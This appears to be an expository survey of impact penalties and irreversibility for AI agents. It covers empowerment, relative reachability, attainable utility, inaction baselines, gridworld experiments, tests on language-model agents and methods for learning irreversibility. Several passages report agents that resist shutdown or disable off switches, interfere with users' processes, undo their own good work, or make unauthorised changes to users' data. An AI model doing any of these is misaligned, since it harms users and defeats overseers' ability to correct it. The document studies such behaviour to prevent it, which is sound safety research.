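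Rewarding an agent for gaining ability makes sense in the model because the correction arrives whatever the agent does. Turner, Saxena and Tadepalli warn that a real agent might use its new abilities to prevent the correction. They describe the choice between counting losses, all changes or the net change as still "more of an art than a science".

### Counting options in bits

*Empowerment* measures how much an actor's choices can determine what happens next. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013), in *Empowerment*, introduce it by asking why people would rather own a corkscrew than not, even when they have no bottle to open. Their answer is that people like to be prepared. They measure preparedness with channel capacity, a quantity that engineers use for the amount of information a telephone line can carry. In this case, the "message" is the agent's choice of actions A and the "signal" is the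 resulting state S as the agent senses it:

empowerment = max over p(A) of [H(S) − H(S | A)].

H(S) is the uncertainty about the resulting state before the agent's choice is known, and H(S | A) is the uncertainty that remains once it is known. The difference measures, in bits, how much the agent's choice determines the resulting state. The maximum is over every way of choosing actions, so the measure describes the influence the agent could have, whether or not it uses that influence.

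If every action has one certain result, empowerment is the base-2 logarithm of the number of states the agent can reach. With enough time, it is log<sub>2</sub> 5 = 2.32 bits from A or B, log<sub>2</sub> 3 = 1.58 bits from C, and 0 from E. Empowerment is lower when actions are unreliable. An agent that can choose between two results has 1 bit if its choice always works, about 0.53 bits if it gets the wrong result one time in ten, and 0 bits if it gets the wrong result half the time. The number of reachable states is two in all three cases.

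Empowerment depends heavily on how many steps are allowed. The values below are for the folder example, where staying put counts as a step.

| Steps allowed | From A | From B | From C | From E |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.00 | 1.00 | 1.58 | 0 |
| 2 | 2.32 | 2.00 | 1.58 | 0 |
| 3 or more | 2.32 | 2.32 | 1.58 | 0 |

If the designers looked only one step ahead, deleting the original would appear to leave the agent with more options than archiving the copy. The result also depends on what counts as an outcome. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (2026) uses a version of empowerment that counts distinguishable sequences of states instead of final states. Over two steps there are ten such sequences from A and six from C, so empowerment is 3.32 bits at A and 2.58 bits at C.

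Empowerment measures large losses better than relative reachability does. With a hundred vases, each one the agent breaks halves the number of reachable states and so lowers empowerment by exactly one bit, whether it is the first or the last.

Krakovna and colleagues criticise empowerment for not registering when one option replaces another, as when the vase replaces the sushi. In the folder example, suppose the agent has a single chance to swap the user's document for a different one that it could archive, summarise or wipe in the same ways. Once the chance has passed, the agent can reach five states whether or not it made the swap, so its empowerment is 2.32 bits in both cases. But the two sets of states share only the empty folder, so the swap puts four of the nine possible states out of reach, and undiscounted relative reachability gives it a penalty of 4/9, or 0.44.

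The measures differ because relative reachability compares each state separately before averaging, while empowerment combines all the states into one number before comparing them. The net formula of Turner, Saxena and Tadepalli can also miss the swap, because gains on the new document cancel losses on the old one. If the user were equally likely to want either document, the swap would do no harm on average and a penalty would be a mistake. Krakovna's objection is strongest when people are more likely to value what they already have, which is usually true of their own files.

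*The Geometry of Empowerment* (Ji, Levine and colleagues, 2026) shows when empowerment is a good guide to future usefulness. It considers an agent that learns a set of skills, is then given a goal it didn't know in advance, and picks the skill that best suits that goal. The paper proves that the agent's average score is at least a fixed fraction of its empowerment, provided there are finitely many states and the goal is equally likely to favour any of them. This is only a minimum, so an agent with more empowerment doesn't always adapt better. In one example, an agent that can reliably reach either of two states has more empowerment than one that can reach any of three less reliably, but the second agent adapts better.

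The guarantee no longer holds when some states matter more than others. Ji and colleagues show that an agent can then have arbitrarily high empowerment and almost no ability to adapt, because it can influence only things that nobody cares about. A similar problem arises when states vary continuously. An agent that can place a cup in any of a million positions within a millimetre of each other has about 20 bits of empowerment, but hardly any goal depends on which position it picks.

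Designers also have to be careful about telling an agent to maximise its own empowerment. Salge and colleagues treat zero empowerment as equivalent to death and note that an agent maximising its empowerment has a natural drive to avoid dying. That drive may suit a model of animal behaviour, but it gives an AI system a reason to resist being switched off.

### How much the penalty should count

Designers must choose the weight on the penalty in all of these measures. Turner and colleagues suggest starting with a high weight, at which the agent does nothing, and lowering it until the agent does its job. Lindner and colleagues object that, as the weight falls, the agent might go straight from doing nothing to doing something unsafe.

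This can happen even with the folder. Suppose the agent gets a reward of 1 for each stored file it gets rid of, archived files still count as stored, and the designers apply an undiscounted relative reachability penalty once. Leaving only a summary then scores 1 − 0.4β, and wiping the folder scores 2 − 0.8β. If β is above 2.5, both scores are negative and the agent does nothing. If β is below 2.5, wiping the folder always scores higher, so no value of β makes the agent prefer leaving the summary.

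If leaving the summary earned 1.2 instead of 1, the agent would choose it when β was between 2 and 3. But a designer who started with β at 7 and kept halving it would skip that range, going from 3.5, where the agent does nothing, to 1.75, where it wipes the folder. With unreachability, no value of β would make the agent choose to leave the summary, because both actions always have the same penalty.

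The formula of Turner, Saxena and Tadepalli sets the weight from p, the chance of correction at each step. If designers expect to correct the agent after ten steps on average, p is 0.1 and the weight is about 0.11. If they expect to correct it after two, p is 0.5 and the weight is 1. An agent that nobody will ever correct gets a weight of 0, because it gains nothing by staying ready for a goal it will never receive. Quasi-option value disappears for the same reason when a planner learns nothing. The formula applies only if the designers can say how likely each possible goal is and express all of them in the same units as the task reward.

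Another approach is to adjust the weight while the agent works. Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, replace AUP's auxiliary goals with any set of scores that rate an action, such as the judgements of smaller language models. They penalise an action by how much its scores differ from those of a cautious default action, and update the weight after each outcome:

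new weight = old weight + η × (loss − target).

The loss is 1 after a bad outcome and 0 otherwise. The target is the rate of bad outcomes that the designers will accept, and η sets the size of each adjustment. With a target of 5 percent and η at 0.1, a bad outcome raises the weight by 0.095 and a good one lowers it by 0.005, so 19 good outcomes cancel the increase from one bad one.

Overman and Bayati prove that the long-run rate of bad outcomes will not exceed the target, as long as a high enough weight makes the agent act safely. In tests on programming tasks and text-based games, the observed rates closely matched the targets. The method suits frequent, minor harms that people notice quickly. It is less useful against rare, irreversible harms, because the weight rises only after a harm has happened.

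Designers can avoid choosing a weight by ranking the agent's aims instead. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) ranks three aims above the task, in strict order: obeying commands, keeping the off switch accessible and keeping a version of the AUP penalty low. The agent considers the task only when choosing among the actions that do best on the higher-ranked aims, so no task reward can lead it to block the switch. But taken literally, a strict order would also stop the agent from breaking eggs to make an omelette if leaving them alone gave a lower penalty.

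The other choice is how much each state or goal should count within the penalty. Krakovna and colleagues show that relative reachability and attainable utility are both versions of

d(s; s′) = Σ w<sub>x</sub> × f(V<sub>x</sub>(s′) − V<sub>x</sub>(s)),

where x is a state or a goal, V<sub>x</sub> is how reachable or attainable it is, w<sub>x</sub> is its weight, and f either ignores gains or counts them as changes. Both methods normally give every x the same weight.

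Changing β cannot make up for poor weights. Lindner and colleagues describe an AI system that runs a chemical plant and pays a penalty for each kilogram of waste. Suppose one process releases ten kilograms of harmless oxygen and another makes the same product but releases one kilogram of poison. The poisonous process gets the lower penalty, so the system will choose it unless β is so high that the plant shuts down. The designers have to give poison a much larger weight than oxygen, which means deciding which effects matter. Lindner and colleagues warn that the designers can get these weights wrong in the same way they got the original reward wrong.

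## Compared with what is an option lost?

The penalties worked out for the folder all compared an action with staying in A. That choice was easy because nothing in the folder changes unless the agent changes it. In most workplaces people delete files, eat food and finish projects while the agent is working, so a measure of lost options has to separate the losses the agent causes from those that would have happened anyway. Researchers have mainly used three baselines to do this:

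- The *starting-state* baseline is the situation in which the agent began.
- The *inaction* baseline is the situation that would exist now if the agent had never done anything.
- The *stepwise inaction* baseline is the situation that would exist now if the agent had done nothing in place of its latest action.

Suppose the user has scheduled a clean-up that will delete the original at midnight, taking the folder from A to C. The agent can cancel it at the last moment. The table gives the penalties under undiscounted relative reachability, counting gains as well as losses.

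| Baseline | The agent lets the clean-up run | The agent cancels it and keeps the original | The agent cancels it, then deletes the original itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting state | 0.4 at every step | 0 | 0.4 at every step after the deletion |
| Inaction | 0 | 0.4 at every step | 0.4 at every step until the deletion, then 0 |
| Stepwise inaction | 0 | 0.4 once | 0.4 twice |

The starting-state baseline gives the agent a reason to cancel a clean-up that the user wanted. If the user asks the agent to save the file, the inaction baseline gives the agent a reason to delete it afterwards. The stepwise baseline creates neither incentive, but it has other faults.

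### Stopping what other people are doing

Krakovna and colleagues call the first fault *interference*, and their standard example is an agent that takes sushi off a conveyor belt before a customer can eat it. Turner and colleagues point out that the starting-state baseline can penalise even the movement of a clock's hands. The baseline works well where only the agent causes change, but Naiff and Goel drop it from their review because the real world has other sources of change.

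### Undoing a good deed

The inaction baseline removes the reason to interfere, but it can cause *offsetting*, in which an agent reverses what it has just achieved. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of an agent that earns a reward for taking a vase off a belt that is carrying it towards a fall. The vase would have broken if the agent had never acted, so the agent receives a penalty at every step while the vase stays whole. It can end the penalty by collecting the reward and then putting the vase back on the belt.

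Counting only losses does not always prevent this. In the folder example, with losses only and a discount of 0.9, the agent is penalized 0.038 at every step for keeping the rescued original, because C and D are each one move further away than they would have been after the clean-up. This adds up to 0.76 over twenty steps, and deleting the file reduces the penalty per step to zero. Without the discount, keeping the file carries no penalty, so the agent has nothing to offset.

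Offsetting becomes more dangerous with time. Naiff and Goel note that reversing an old change may do severe harm, because people may have made decisions that rely on it. The baseline also becomes harder to work out. The agent has to estimate the state of a world that has been diverging from the real one since the agent started, and for a whole society nobody can say what that world would be.

"Never acted" also has more than one meaning. If an agent is switched on and does nothing, people may keep waiting for it, whereas people who never had the agent would have made other arrangements. Armstrong and Levinstein used the world in which the AI was never switched on as their baseline. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) also describes the world without an agent separately from anything the agent could do in it, and uses that world as a threshold.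 An agent does harm if people end up worse off than they would have been without it. To judge how much harm, the paper adds a second, much lower reference point, roughly the value of a world that lacks everything people have done to improve it. A robot that breaks a vase falls slightly below the threshold but stays far above the lower point.

A threshold of this kind gives an agent no reason to break a rescued vase, because returning to the baseline gains it nothing. But the threshold measures outcomes by what people value, and impact penalties were meant to work without that knowledge.

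### Doing nothing just now

Turner and colleagues introduced the stepwise baseline to prevent offsetting. The agent receives a penalty for each change once, at the step when it makes the change, and never receives one for doing nothing. After the rescue, the comparison is with a world in which the vase is safe on the floor, so putting it back on the belt counts as a new change.

Each baseline rests on a different assumption about the agent's surroundings. The starting-state baseline makes sense if somebody has already arranged things well, and the inaction baseline makes sense if things will go well when left alone. The stepwise baseline assumes that people and processes keep readjusting to whatever the agent has done, which is the most realistic of these assumptions when the agent works among people.

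The difficulty is with effects that come later. If an agent drops a vase from a tall building, the vase is still whole one step afterwards. By the time it hits the ground, doing nothing would not have saved it, so the agent never pays for breaking it. The usual remedy is an *inaction rollout*, a simulation of what happens if the agent does nothing further. The agent runs one simulation from the state its action produced and another from the state that doing nothing would have produced, and compares the two. Krakovna and colleagues average over all the later steps:

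rollout value = (1 − γ) × Σ γ<sup>k</sup> V(s<sub>k</sub>).

Here s<sub>k</sub> is the state after k more steps of doing nothing, and V measures how reachable a given state is, or how attainable a given goal is, from s<sub>k</sub>. A permanent loss that begins k steps later counts for γ<sup>k</sup> of its full size. If γ is 0.99, a loss that begins after 100 steps counts for 37 percent, and one that begins after 500 steps counts for less than 1 percent. Turner and colleagues instead compare the two simulations at a single later moment, which is simpler but misses anything that happens after that moment.

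Leaving out the simulation can make a penalty almost meaningless. Turner and colleagues consider an agent that will be shut down unless it disables its off switch within two steps, and an auxiliary goal that gives a reward of 1 for every step the agent stays on. With their discount of 0.996, this goal's value is 250 if the agent disables the switch at once and 249 if it does nothing for one step, because it could still disable the switch at the next step. The penalty before scaling is therefore 1, whereas a comparison with the shutdown itself would make it 250.

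Even with simulation, an agent may have no incentive to prevent damage it has set in motion. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) gives a toy example in which an agent has to open the front door to go to a shop. If it leaves the door open, the wind will knock over a vase. The simulation predicts this, so the measure penalizes the agent for the broken vase when it opens the door. From then on, the baseline of doing nothing includes a broken vase, so closing the door doesn't reduce the agent's penalty. If the measure counts every change, closing the door adds a further penalty, because it saves a vase that would otherwise have broken.

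Closing the door is a desirable kind of offsetting, but the stepwise baseline removes the incentive for all offsetting, so it cannot encourage an agent to tidy up after itself. Naiff and Goel suggest a compromise in which the agent chooses a plan for a limited period and compares it with doing nothing from the start of that period. The agent would then have a reason to close the door but not to reverse what it did before the period began. The agent could still ignore effects that appear after the period ends.

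### When doing nothing is the dangerous choice

Krakovna and colleagues give a case in which the stepwise baseline fails even without a delay. An agent is driving a car along a winding road, where doing nothing at any moment would cause a crash. Spilling coffee over the seats takes away no options compared with crashing, so the agent receives no penalty for it. Naiff and Goel extend the point to any task in which a sudden interruption does harm. A software agent moving a database would have the same problem if stopping halfway left the data unusable, since almost any careless way of finishing would look harmless by comparison.

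The inaction baseline handles the coffee better, because if the driver had never acted, the car would still be parked with the coffee in its cup. But this baseline also counts the whole journey as a change. Another remedy is a better default, such as following the road. Krakovna and colleagues say this is hard to define without reference to the task, and a general penalty is much less convenient if the designer has to write a new default for every task.

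### The gridworld experiments of 2018 and 2019

The first tests of these ideas were small puzzles on grids. In a 2018 post, *AI Safety*, Krakovna reported that relative reachability, measured against the default outcome, behaved correctly with both the sushi and the vase on the belt. In the 2019 revision of their paper, Krakovna and colleagues crossed the three baselines with three measures, namely unreachability, relative reachability and attainable utility. They used three tasks:

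- In Sushi, the agent earns 50 points for reaching a goal, and it can get there equally fast with or without taking the dish off the belt.
- In Vase, it earns 50 points for taking the vase off the belt and then has the rest of a 20-step run in which to put it back.
- In Box, it has to push a box out of its way without trapping it in a corner.

The researchers trained a simple learning agent on each task for 10,000 rounds and averaged the results over 20 runs. They judged the agent by a score it could not observe, which was 1 for desired behaviour and 0 for undesired.

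| Measure | Starting-state baseline | Inaction baseline | Stepwise baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unreachability | Fails Box | Fails Box, and Vase if discounted | Fails Box |
| Relative reachability | Fails Sushi | Passes all three only if undiscounted and counting losses alone | Passes all three |
| Attainable utility | Fails Sushi | Fails Vase, or passes it only some of the time | Passes all three |

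Unreachability passes the Sushi test with the starting-state baseline only by accident. The agent can't get back to the exact starting state whatever it does, so the penalty is always at its maximum and doesn't affect which actions the agent chooses.

For each combination, the researchers tried eight penalty weights and kept the one with the best hidden score. The failures are convincing because none of the eight weights prevented them. The successes are weaker evidence, since a designer who could not see the hidden score might not have found a weight that worked.

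Turner and colleagues used five tasks, each with a reward of 1 for success and a hidden penalty of 2 for the side effect. Options is the box puzzle, and Offset is the vase on the belt. In Damage, the agent can bump into a person pacing across its path. In Correction, it can disable an off switch. In Interference, it has an incentive to block a pallet on its way to someone. The full AUP method used 30 random auxiliary goals, the stepwise baseline and simulations of up to nine steps, and it penalized gains as well as losses. The researchers then varied these choices to see which mattered.

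| Agent | Options | Damage | Correction | Offset | Interference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full AUP | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| AUP, starting-state baseline | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass | Fail |
| AUP, inaction baseline | Pass | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass |
| AUP, losses only | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| AUP, learned without simulation | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Relative reachability | Pass | Pass | Fail | Fail | Pass |
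| No penalty | Fail | Fail | Fail | Pass | Pass |

The agent with no penalty passes Offset and Interference because those tasks test for faults that a penalty can introduce. Likewise, in the tests by Krakovna and colleagues, an agent with no penalty scored 0.98 on Vase and 0.8 on Sushi. A badly chosen baseline can therefore make an agent behave worse than it would with no safety measure.

Relative reachability passes every task in one paper and fails two out of five in the other because the two papers tested different versions. Turner and colleagues combined it with the inaction baseline, a discount and a penalty on losses only. The baseline and the discount together explain the failure on Offset, just as they gave the folder agent a reason to delete the file it had saved. Turner and colleagues note that the undiscounted version passes, which probably also explains Krakovna's favourable report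 in 2018. Their version failed Correction because it counted only losses.

Turner and colleagues expected relative reachability to pass all five tasks if it used the stepwise baseline and counted every change. This is a reasonable inference from their table, but neither group tested that combination on the off-switch task. Krakovna and colleagues had results on that task only for the other two baselines, because their method of simulating the future did not work there.

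The papers also report different results for the starting-state baseline. In the tests by Krakovna and colleagues, agents with this baseline left the off switch alone, but in those by Turner and colleagues, the AUP agent disabled the switch when it used this baseline. The penalty weight may explain the difference. Turner and colleagues fixed theirs at 0.67 and found that this agent left the switch alone only with a weight above 1, whereas Krakovna and colleagues chose the best-scoring weight from a range up to 300.

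Both teams gave the agents that simulated inaction an exact model of what would happen if they did nothing. The experiments therefore show which baselines create bad incentives when the agent predicts perfectly, but not how an agent would fare with a mistaken prediction.

### Rewarding what would have been possible anyway

By 2020, Krakovna and colleagues considered these penalties "somewhat ad-hoc" and wanted a firmer foundation for them. They reasoned that side effects matter because people may later want the agent to do something else in the same environment. Their *future tasks* method therefore rewards the agent for remaining able to carry out an unknown later task. Each possible task is to reach a particular state, all tasks are equally likely, and a task n steps away is worth γ<sup>n</sup>.

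On its own, this reward again encourages interference. With a discount of 0.9, the agent can expect 0.902 from a random later task in the folder if it is in A, and 0.56 if it is in C. It therefore has a reason to cancel the midnight clean-up, because later tasks that need the original are possible only if the file survives.

The solution is to count only tasks that would have been possible by default. The method imagines a second agent that has followed a default course, such as doing nothing, since the beginning. Both agents then set off for the same goal, and the reward arrives only when the slower of them gets there. If the real agent needs n steps and the imaginary one needs n′, the task is worth

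γ<sup>max(n, n′)</sup>.

If the clean-up would have deleted the original, the imaginary agent never reaches a state that contains it, so those tasks are worth nothing to either agent. Letting the clean-up run is still worth 0.56, but cancelling it is now worth 0.522, so the agent lets it run. The difference, 0.038, is the relative reachability penalty for keeping the original. Krakovna and colleagues show that the two methods create the same incentives whenever every action has only one possible result.

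They also prove that, in such a world, no course of action earns more of this extra reward than the default. A task's value depends on whichever agent is slower, so the real agent gains nothing by being faster than the imaginary one. An agent with no other task therefore has no reason to depart from the default, which is how the paper defines freedom from interference.

The proof does not cover chance events. Suppose a person will walk into the room and has a 10 percent chance of knocking over a vase. The agent should let the accident happen if it is going to, and otherwise should not break the vase itself. Averaging over the two cases loses this distinction. The comparison has to assume the same chance events in both worlds, and Krakovna and colleagues say it is unclear how to arrange that outside a simulation.

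They tested the method on Sushi, Box, a new task with a vase on the shortest path, and two puzzles in which the agent collects coins among two or three boxes. The table gives the average number of interferences or side effects per run.

| Agent | Sushi | Vase on path | Box | Two boxes | Three boxes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No extra reward | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Reward for being able to return to the start | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
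| Future tasks, no default | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Not run |
| Future tasks, with default | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Not run |
| Future tasks, with default, estimated by a neural network | 0.05 | 0.12 | 0.22 | 0.53 | 1.04 |

Rewarding the ability to return fails in the coin puzzles because coins disappear when the agent collects them. The agent can then never restore the starting state, so it loses no further reward by trapping boxes. The exact version of the future tasks method ran out of memory with three boxes. The neural network version could handle that puzzle but still left about one side effect per run, so making the method practical also made it less reliable, even at this small scale.

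The method compares the agent with one that has done nothing since the beginning, so the agent has a reason to close the door on the way to the shop. It also brings back the risk that the agent will put a rescued vase back on the belt. Krakovna and colleagues rely on the task reward to prevent this. If the designers reward the agent for every moment the vase is intact, rather than for lifting it off the belt, the agent loses the reward if it breaks the vase.

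That asks the designers to get part of the reward right, although the penalty was meant to protect against a faulty reward. Krakovna and colleagues consider this fair because designers only have to state what the task is meant to achieve, not everything the agent should leave alone. They also assume that someone supplies the default course, and leave how to choose it to later work.

### Tests on language-model agents

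Little work from 2025 or 2026 tests baselines or impact penalties on agents built from language models. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) still uses the stepwise baseline, for the original reasons that it penalises each action only once and does not penalise inaction.

The closest test is by Overman and Bayati, whose penalty compares each action with a cautious default. On software tasks, they tried four ways of choosing the default, including the least thorough solution available and the one that reviewing models rated highest on average. With a target of 10 percent bad outcomes, the actual rates were between 9.8 and 11.1 percent. The method adjusts the penalty's weight until the rate matches the target, so agents with different defaults could still behave differently despite similar rates. The tests did not look for interference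 or offsetting.

Overman and Bayati's text-based games had no action for doing nothing, so they used whichever available action involved the fewest ethical violations as the default. Their guarantee assumes that the default never causes a bad outcome. Krakovna and colleagues instead used "default" to mean whatever would happen without the agent, good or bad. A safe default avoids the problem of the winding road, but someone first has to know which action is safe.

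Other recent tests of language models measure side effects without comparing them with what would have happened if the model had done nothing. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) gave 11 models 201 office tasks involving email, calendars and support tickets, and counted every change the user had not authorised. Permission to move one meeting, for example, does not extend to cancelling the whole series. Unauthorised changes occurred in 15.2 percent of runs, and in 12.8 percent of the runs that achieved the user's goal. The rate for individual models ranged from 5.5 to 25.9 percent.

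Checking whether a change was authorised is easier than comparing it with an imagined world. The test also avoids interference and offsetting in the cases above, because nobody asked the agent to take away the sushi or break the rescued vase. But it does not measure how much harm a change does or whether anyone can reverse it, and an agent that stops halfway through a job incurs no penalty for what it leaves undone. It also ignores actions that only read information. *Seen Is Set in Stone* (2026) studies tasks in which reading information can permanently rule out a change that the agent needs to make, and notes that other recent evaluations treat such an action as a wasted step at most.

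## Can an agent learn which actions are irreversible without taking them?

The grid-world agents learned from thousands of practice runs, and the researchers reset the puzzle after each one, so a box that an agent had trapped in a corner was free again in the next run. An agent in a real office or factory gets no such reset. If it learns only by trial and error, it has to take an irreversible action to find out that the action is irreversible.

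Even after taking an action and trying to undo it, an agent can't always be sure whether the action is irreversible. If it gets back to its earlier state, it has shown that the action was reversible, at least on that occasion. If it fails, it may simply have missed a way back. For example, an agent that deletes a file and can't find a copy may have overlooked a backup. Google Research's *Self-Supervised Reversibility-Aware Reinforcement Learning* points out that judging reversibility takes a working knowledge of how the environment behaves, which agents in reinforcement learning usually lack.

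### Traps

Kosoy (2019), in *Delegative Reinforcement Learning*, calls a state a trap if an agent that enters it keeps losing reward in proportion to the time that passes, however well it acts afterwards. An example with two buttons shows that no learner can be guaranteed to avoid traps. In one possible world, button A gives a reward of 1 every time, and button B puts the agent permanently in a state that gives no reward. In the other world, the buttons are swapped. The agent doesn't know which world it is in, so whichever button it presses first could trap it.

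Suppose the agent presses A first with probability q. It falls into the trap with probability 1 − q in one world and q in the other. These probabilities add up to 1, so in at least one world the probability is a half or more. Over 1,000 steps, the agent's expected loss in that world is about 500 or more. A better learning algorithm doesn't help, because the agent can't tell the worlds apart until it has pressed a button.

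Most learning theory avoids the problem by assuming that agents can recover from any mistake, or that someone regularly resets them. Another approach compares the agent only with the best it could still do from its current state. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) point out in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* that, by this standard, an agent in a trap where every action is equally bad counts as a success. Kosoy adds that algorithms guaranteed to meet this standard in a wide range of environments eventually enter every trap they encounter, because they keep trying actions at random.

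### Asking someone who knows

The agent needs some knowledge that it didn't get from its own trials. Kosoy's agent gets it from an adviser. At any step, the agent can hand over the decision and watch what the adviser does. The adviser must never enter a trap and must have some minimum chance of choosing the best long-term action, but it can otherwise perform poorly.

The agent starts with a finite list of hypotheses about how the world works and how the adviser behaves. It picks one, favouring those that fit what it has seen, and follows the best plan for that hypothesis for a while. It takes an action itself only if the adviser might take the same action under every hypothesis still on the list. Otherwise, it lets the adviser decide. The agent's own actions are safe if the true hypothesis is still on the list, because the adviser never enters traps.

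Kosoy proves that the agent's regret and its need for advice both grow more slowly than the length of time it plans for. If that time becomes 10,000 times longer, the bound on total regret grows about 1,000-fold and the bound on the number of handovers grows about tenfold. The proof covers worlds with a limited number of states, where an agent can meet the same situation again.

Real agents rarely face exactly the same situation twice, so *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) lets the agent apply advice about one situation to similar ones. In each round, the agent sees a situation and either acts or asks a mentor what to do. Each action has some chance of avoiding catastrophe, meaning any irreparable harm, and the agent's overall chance of staying safe is the product of these chances across rounds. The agent never observes the chances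 and learns only from the mentor's answers.

Their main assumption, *local generalisation*, limits how badly borrowed advice can go wrong:

|safety of the mentor's action for x − safety of the mentor's action for x′| ≤ L × distance between x and x′.

Both actions are judged in situation x, and L is a constant. If x′ is very similar to x, doing in x what the mentor advised for x′ is nearly as safe as asking again.

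This assumption isn't enough. Suppose situations lie along a line divided into 10,000 sections, and the right one of two actions varies from section to section with no pattern. The wrong action carries an average catastrophe risk of only 1 in 40,000 if L is 1. Over a million rounds, an agent that asks 1,000 questions learns the right action in at most 1,000 sections. It has to guess in the rest and is wrong about 450,000 times. Its chance of avoiding catastrophe is then roughly 1 in 77,000, although the mentor would have been safe. Plaut and colleagues prove more generally that, in the worst case, any agent that asks in a shrinking share of rounds becomes almost certain to cause a catastrophe as the number of rounds grows.

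The outlook is better if the mentor follows some pattern. The agent must know a set of policies that includes the mentor's, and the set must be simple enough for an ordinary learner to master when mistakes are cheap. The agent then works as follows:

1. It predicts what the mentor would do, using the answers it has received so far.
2. It looks for the most similar past situation in which it asked because the case was unfamiliar and the mentor chose that same action.
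3. If that situation is close enough, the agent acts on its prediction. Otherwise it asks.
4. It also asks now and then at random, to improve its predictions.

The learning keeps mistakes rare, and the similarity check limits the harm from each one. Together they push two quantities towards zero: the agent's extra risk compared with the mentor's, and the share of rounds in which the agent asks a question. The guarantee is relative to the mentor, so an agent with a reckless mentor can be reckless too.

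An agent that does nothing useful can easily avoid catastrophe, and the 2024 paper left open whether an agent could also earn a high reward. The 2025 paper proves that it can. It compares separate runs by the agent and the mentor from the same starting point, so if the agent falls into a trap that the mentor avoids, the lost reward counts against the agent at every later step. Even so, as the runs get longer, the agent's average shortfall in reward per step approaches zero, and so does the rate at which it asks the mentor for help.

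The number of questions is the weak point. If a situation takes n numbers to describe, the bound on questions over T steps grows as T<sup>(2n+1)/(2n+2)</sup>. The table gives this value for a million steps, ignoring constant factors.

| Numbers needed to describe a situation | Questions in a million steps | Share of steps |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 32,000 | 3% |
| 10 | 530,000 | 53% |
| 100 | 930,000 | 93% |

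These are upper bounds, and an agent might need far fewer questions in practice. But the paper calls them "only barely sublinear" when n is large, and says the algorithm isn't ready for use. The algorithm also needs a perfect measure of similarity. In the paper's example, a 3 mm spot and a 3.1 mm spot on an X-ray normally carry much the same risk of cancer, but if the risk jumped at 3 mm, the measure would have to place the two far apart. Such jumps are common in software, where a one-character change can turn a command that lists files into one that deletes them.

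### Learning to go back

Other researchers have tried to estimate irreversibility from an agent's own experience. In 2017, Eysenbach, Gu, Ibarz and Levine introduced Leave No Trace, which trains two policies together. One does the task, and the other, the reset policy, tries to return the agent to its starting conditions. The reset policy learns to estimate how well it would do this from each state, so a low estimate is a warning that the agent has done something it can't undo. If an attempted reset fails, the agent asks a person to restore the starting conditions.

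The typical error is to judge an action irreversible when the agent merely lacks the skill to undo it. Early in training, the reset policy fails from many states that a more practised one could leave. Xie, Tajwar and colleagues (2022) found in *When to Ask for Help* that Leave No Trace requested significantly more resets than their own method on two simulated robot-arm tasks. Leave No Trace also considers only whether the agent can return to the start, so, like the unreachability penalty, it does little to keep the agent from making things worse once it can no longer return.

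### The arrow of time

People can usually tell when a film is running backwards, because broken vases don't reassemble themselves. Rahaman, Wolf and colleagues (2019), in *Learning the Arrow of Time*, trained a neural network to make use of the same asymmetry. The network gives each state s a number h(s), and training adjusts these numbers to maximise

average of [h(next state) − h(state)] − λ × average of [h(next state) − h(state)]<sup>2</sup>.

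The first term rewards numbers that increase over time. The second discourages large jumps, which is one of several ways to keep the numbers from growing without limit. If the agent moves back and forth between two states equally often, any increase in one direction is lost in the other, so the best solution gives both states the same number. If the agent only moves from one state to the other, the later state gets a higher number.

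The solution is easy to work out for two states when the agent makes p moves in one direction and q in the other:

rise in h = (p − q) / [2λ(p + q)].

A move that the agent never reverses gets the full rise of 1/(2λ). If the agent makes the move 99 times and reverses it once, the rise is still 98 percent of the full amount. The arrow therefore measures how often the agent went back, not whether it could have, so a move whose repair is possible but hard to find scores almost the same as one that cannot be repaired.

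Rahaman and colleagues used records of agents acting at random. On a 7 × 7 grid where vases vanish when the agent walks into them, h stayed level as the agent moved about and jumped by a similar amount for each vase it destroyed. So h measured how many vases were broken, which relative reachability measures poorly once many are gone. In Sokoban, a puzzle in which an agent can push boxes but not pull them, h rose sharply when a box went against a wall. The agent sometimes got a box away from a wall again, and h could then fall.

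The same experiments showed that the network can be misled. When the researchers added random noise to the state, the jumps for broken vases remained clear. But when they added a clock, h also rose with every tick, because the clock only moves forward. In a task where a car rolls about in a valley, the arrow was informative only if there was friction. Without friction, the car swings back and forth forever, and no state reliably comes later than another.

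The records also have to come from a suitable agent. Rahaman and colleagues imagine training the network on records of someone practising kintsugi, the Japanese art of mending broken pottery. In those records broken pots come first and whole ones later, so the network would treat mending as irreversible. Random behaviour avoids this problem, but it may never reach the parts of a complicated environment where the important irreversible actions are. Two states can also have the same h even though no route connects them, so equal values don't prove that the agent can return.

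### Which came first?

Grinsztajn, Ferret and colleagues (2021), in *There Is No Turning Back*, train a classifier to predict which of two randomly chosen moments from an agent's past came first. If a pair of events always occurs in the same order, an irreversible step probably lies between them. The method doesn't need a model of the world or human-labeled examples.

*Learning to Undo* (2025), a recent paper that uses the same idea, gives the score for a move from s to s′ as

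order score = times s′ comes after s / times both occur in the same run.

Each pair of visits counts once, and in practice only if the two visits are close together in time. A score near 1 suggests that the move is irreversible, and a score near 0.5 suggests that the agent can move in either direction. An action with several possible outcomes gets the average of their scores.

In the folder example, an agent that keeps archiving and restoring the working copy visits A, B, A, B and so on. After four visits, A comes before B in three of the four pairs of A and B visits, so archiving scores 0.75. After 20 visits, the score falls to 0.55. Deleting the original always scores 1, because A never follows C.

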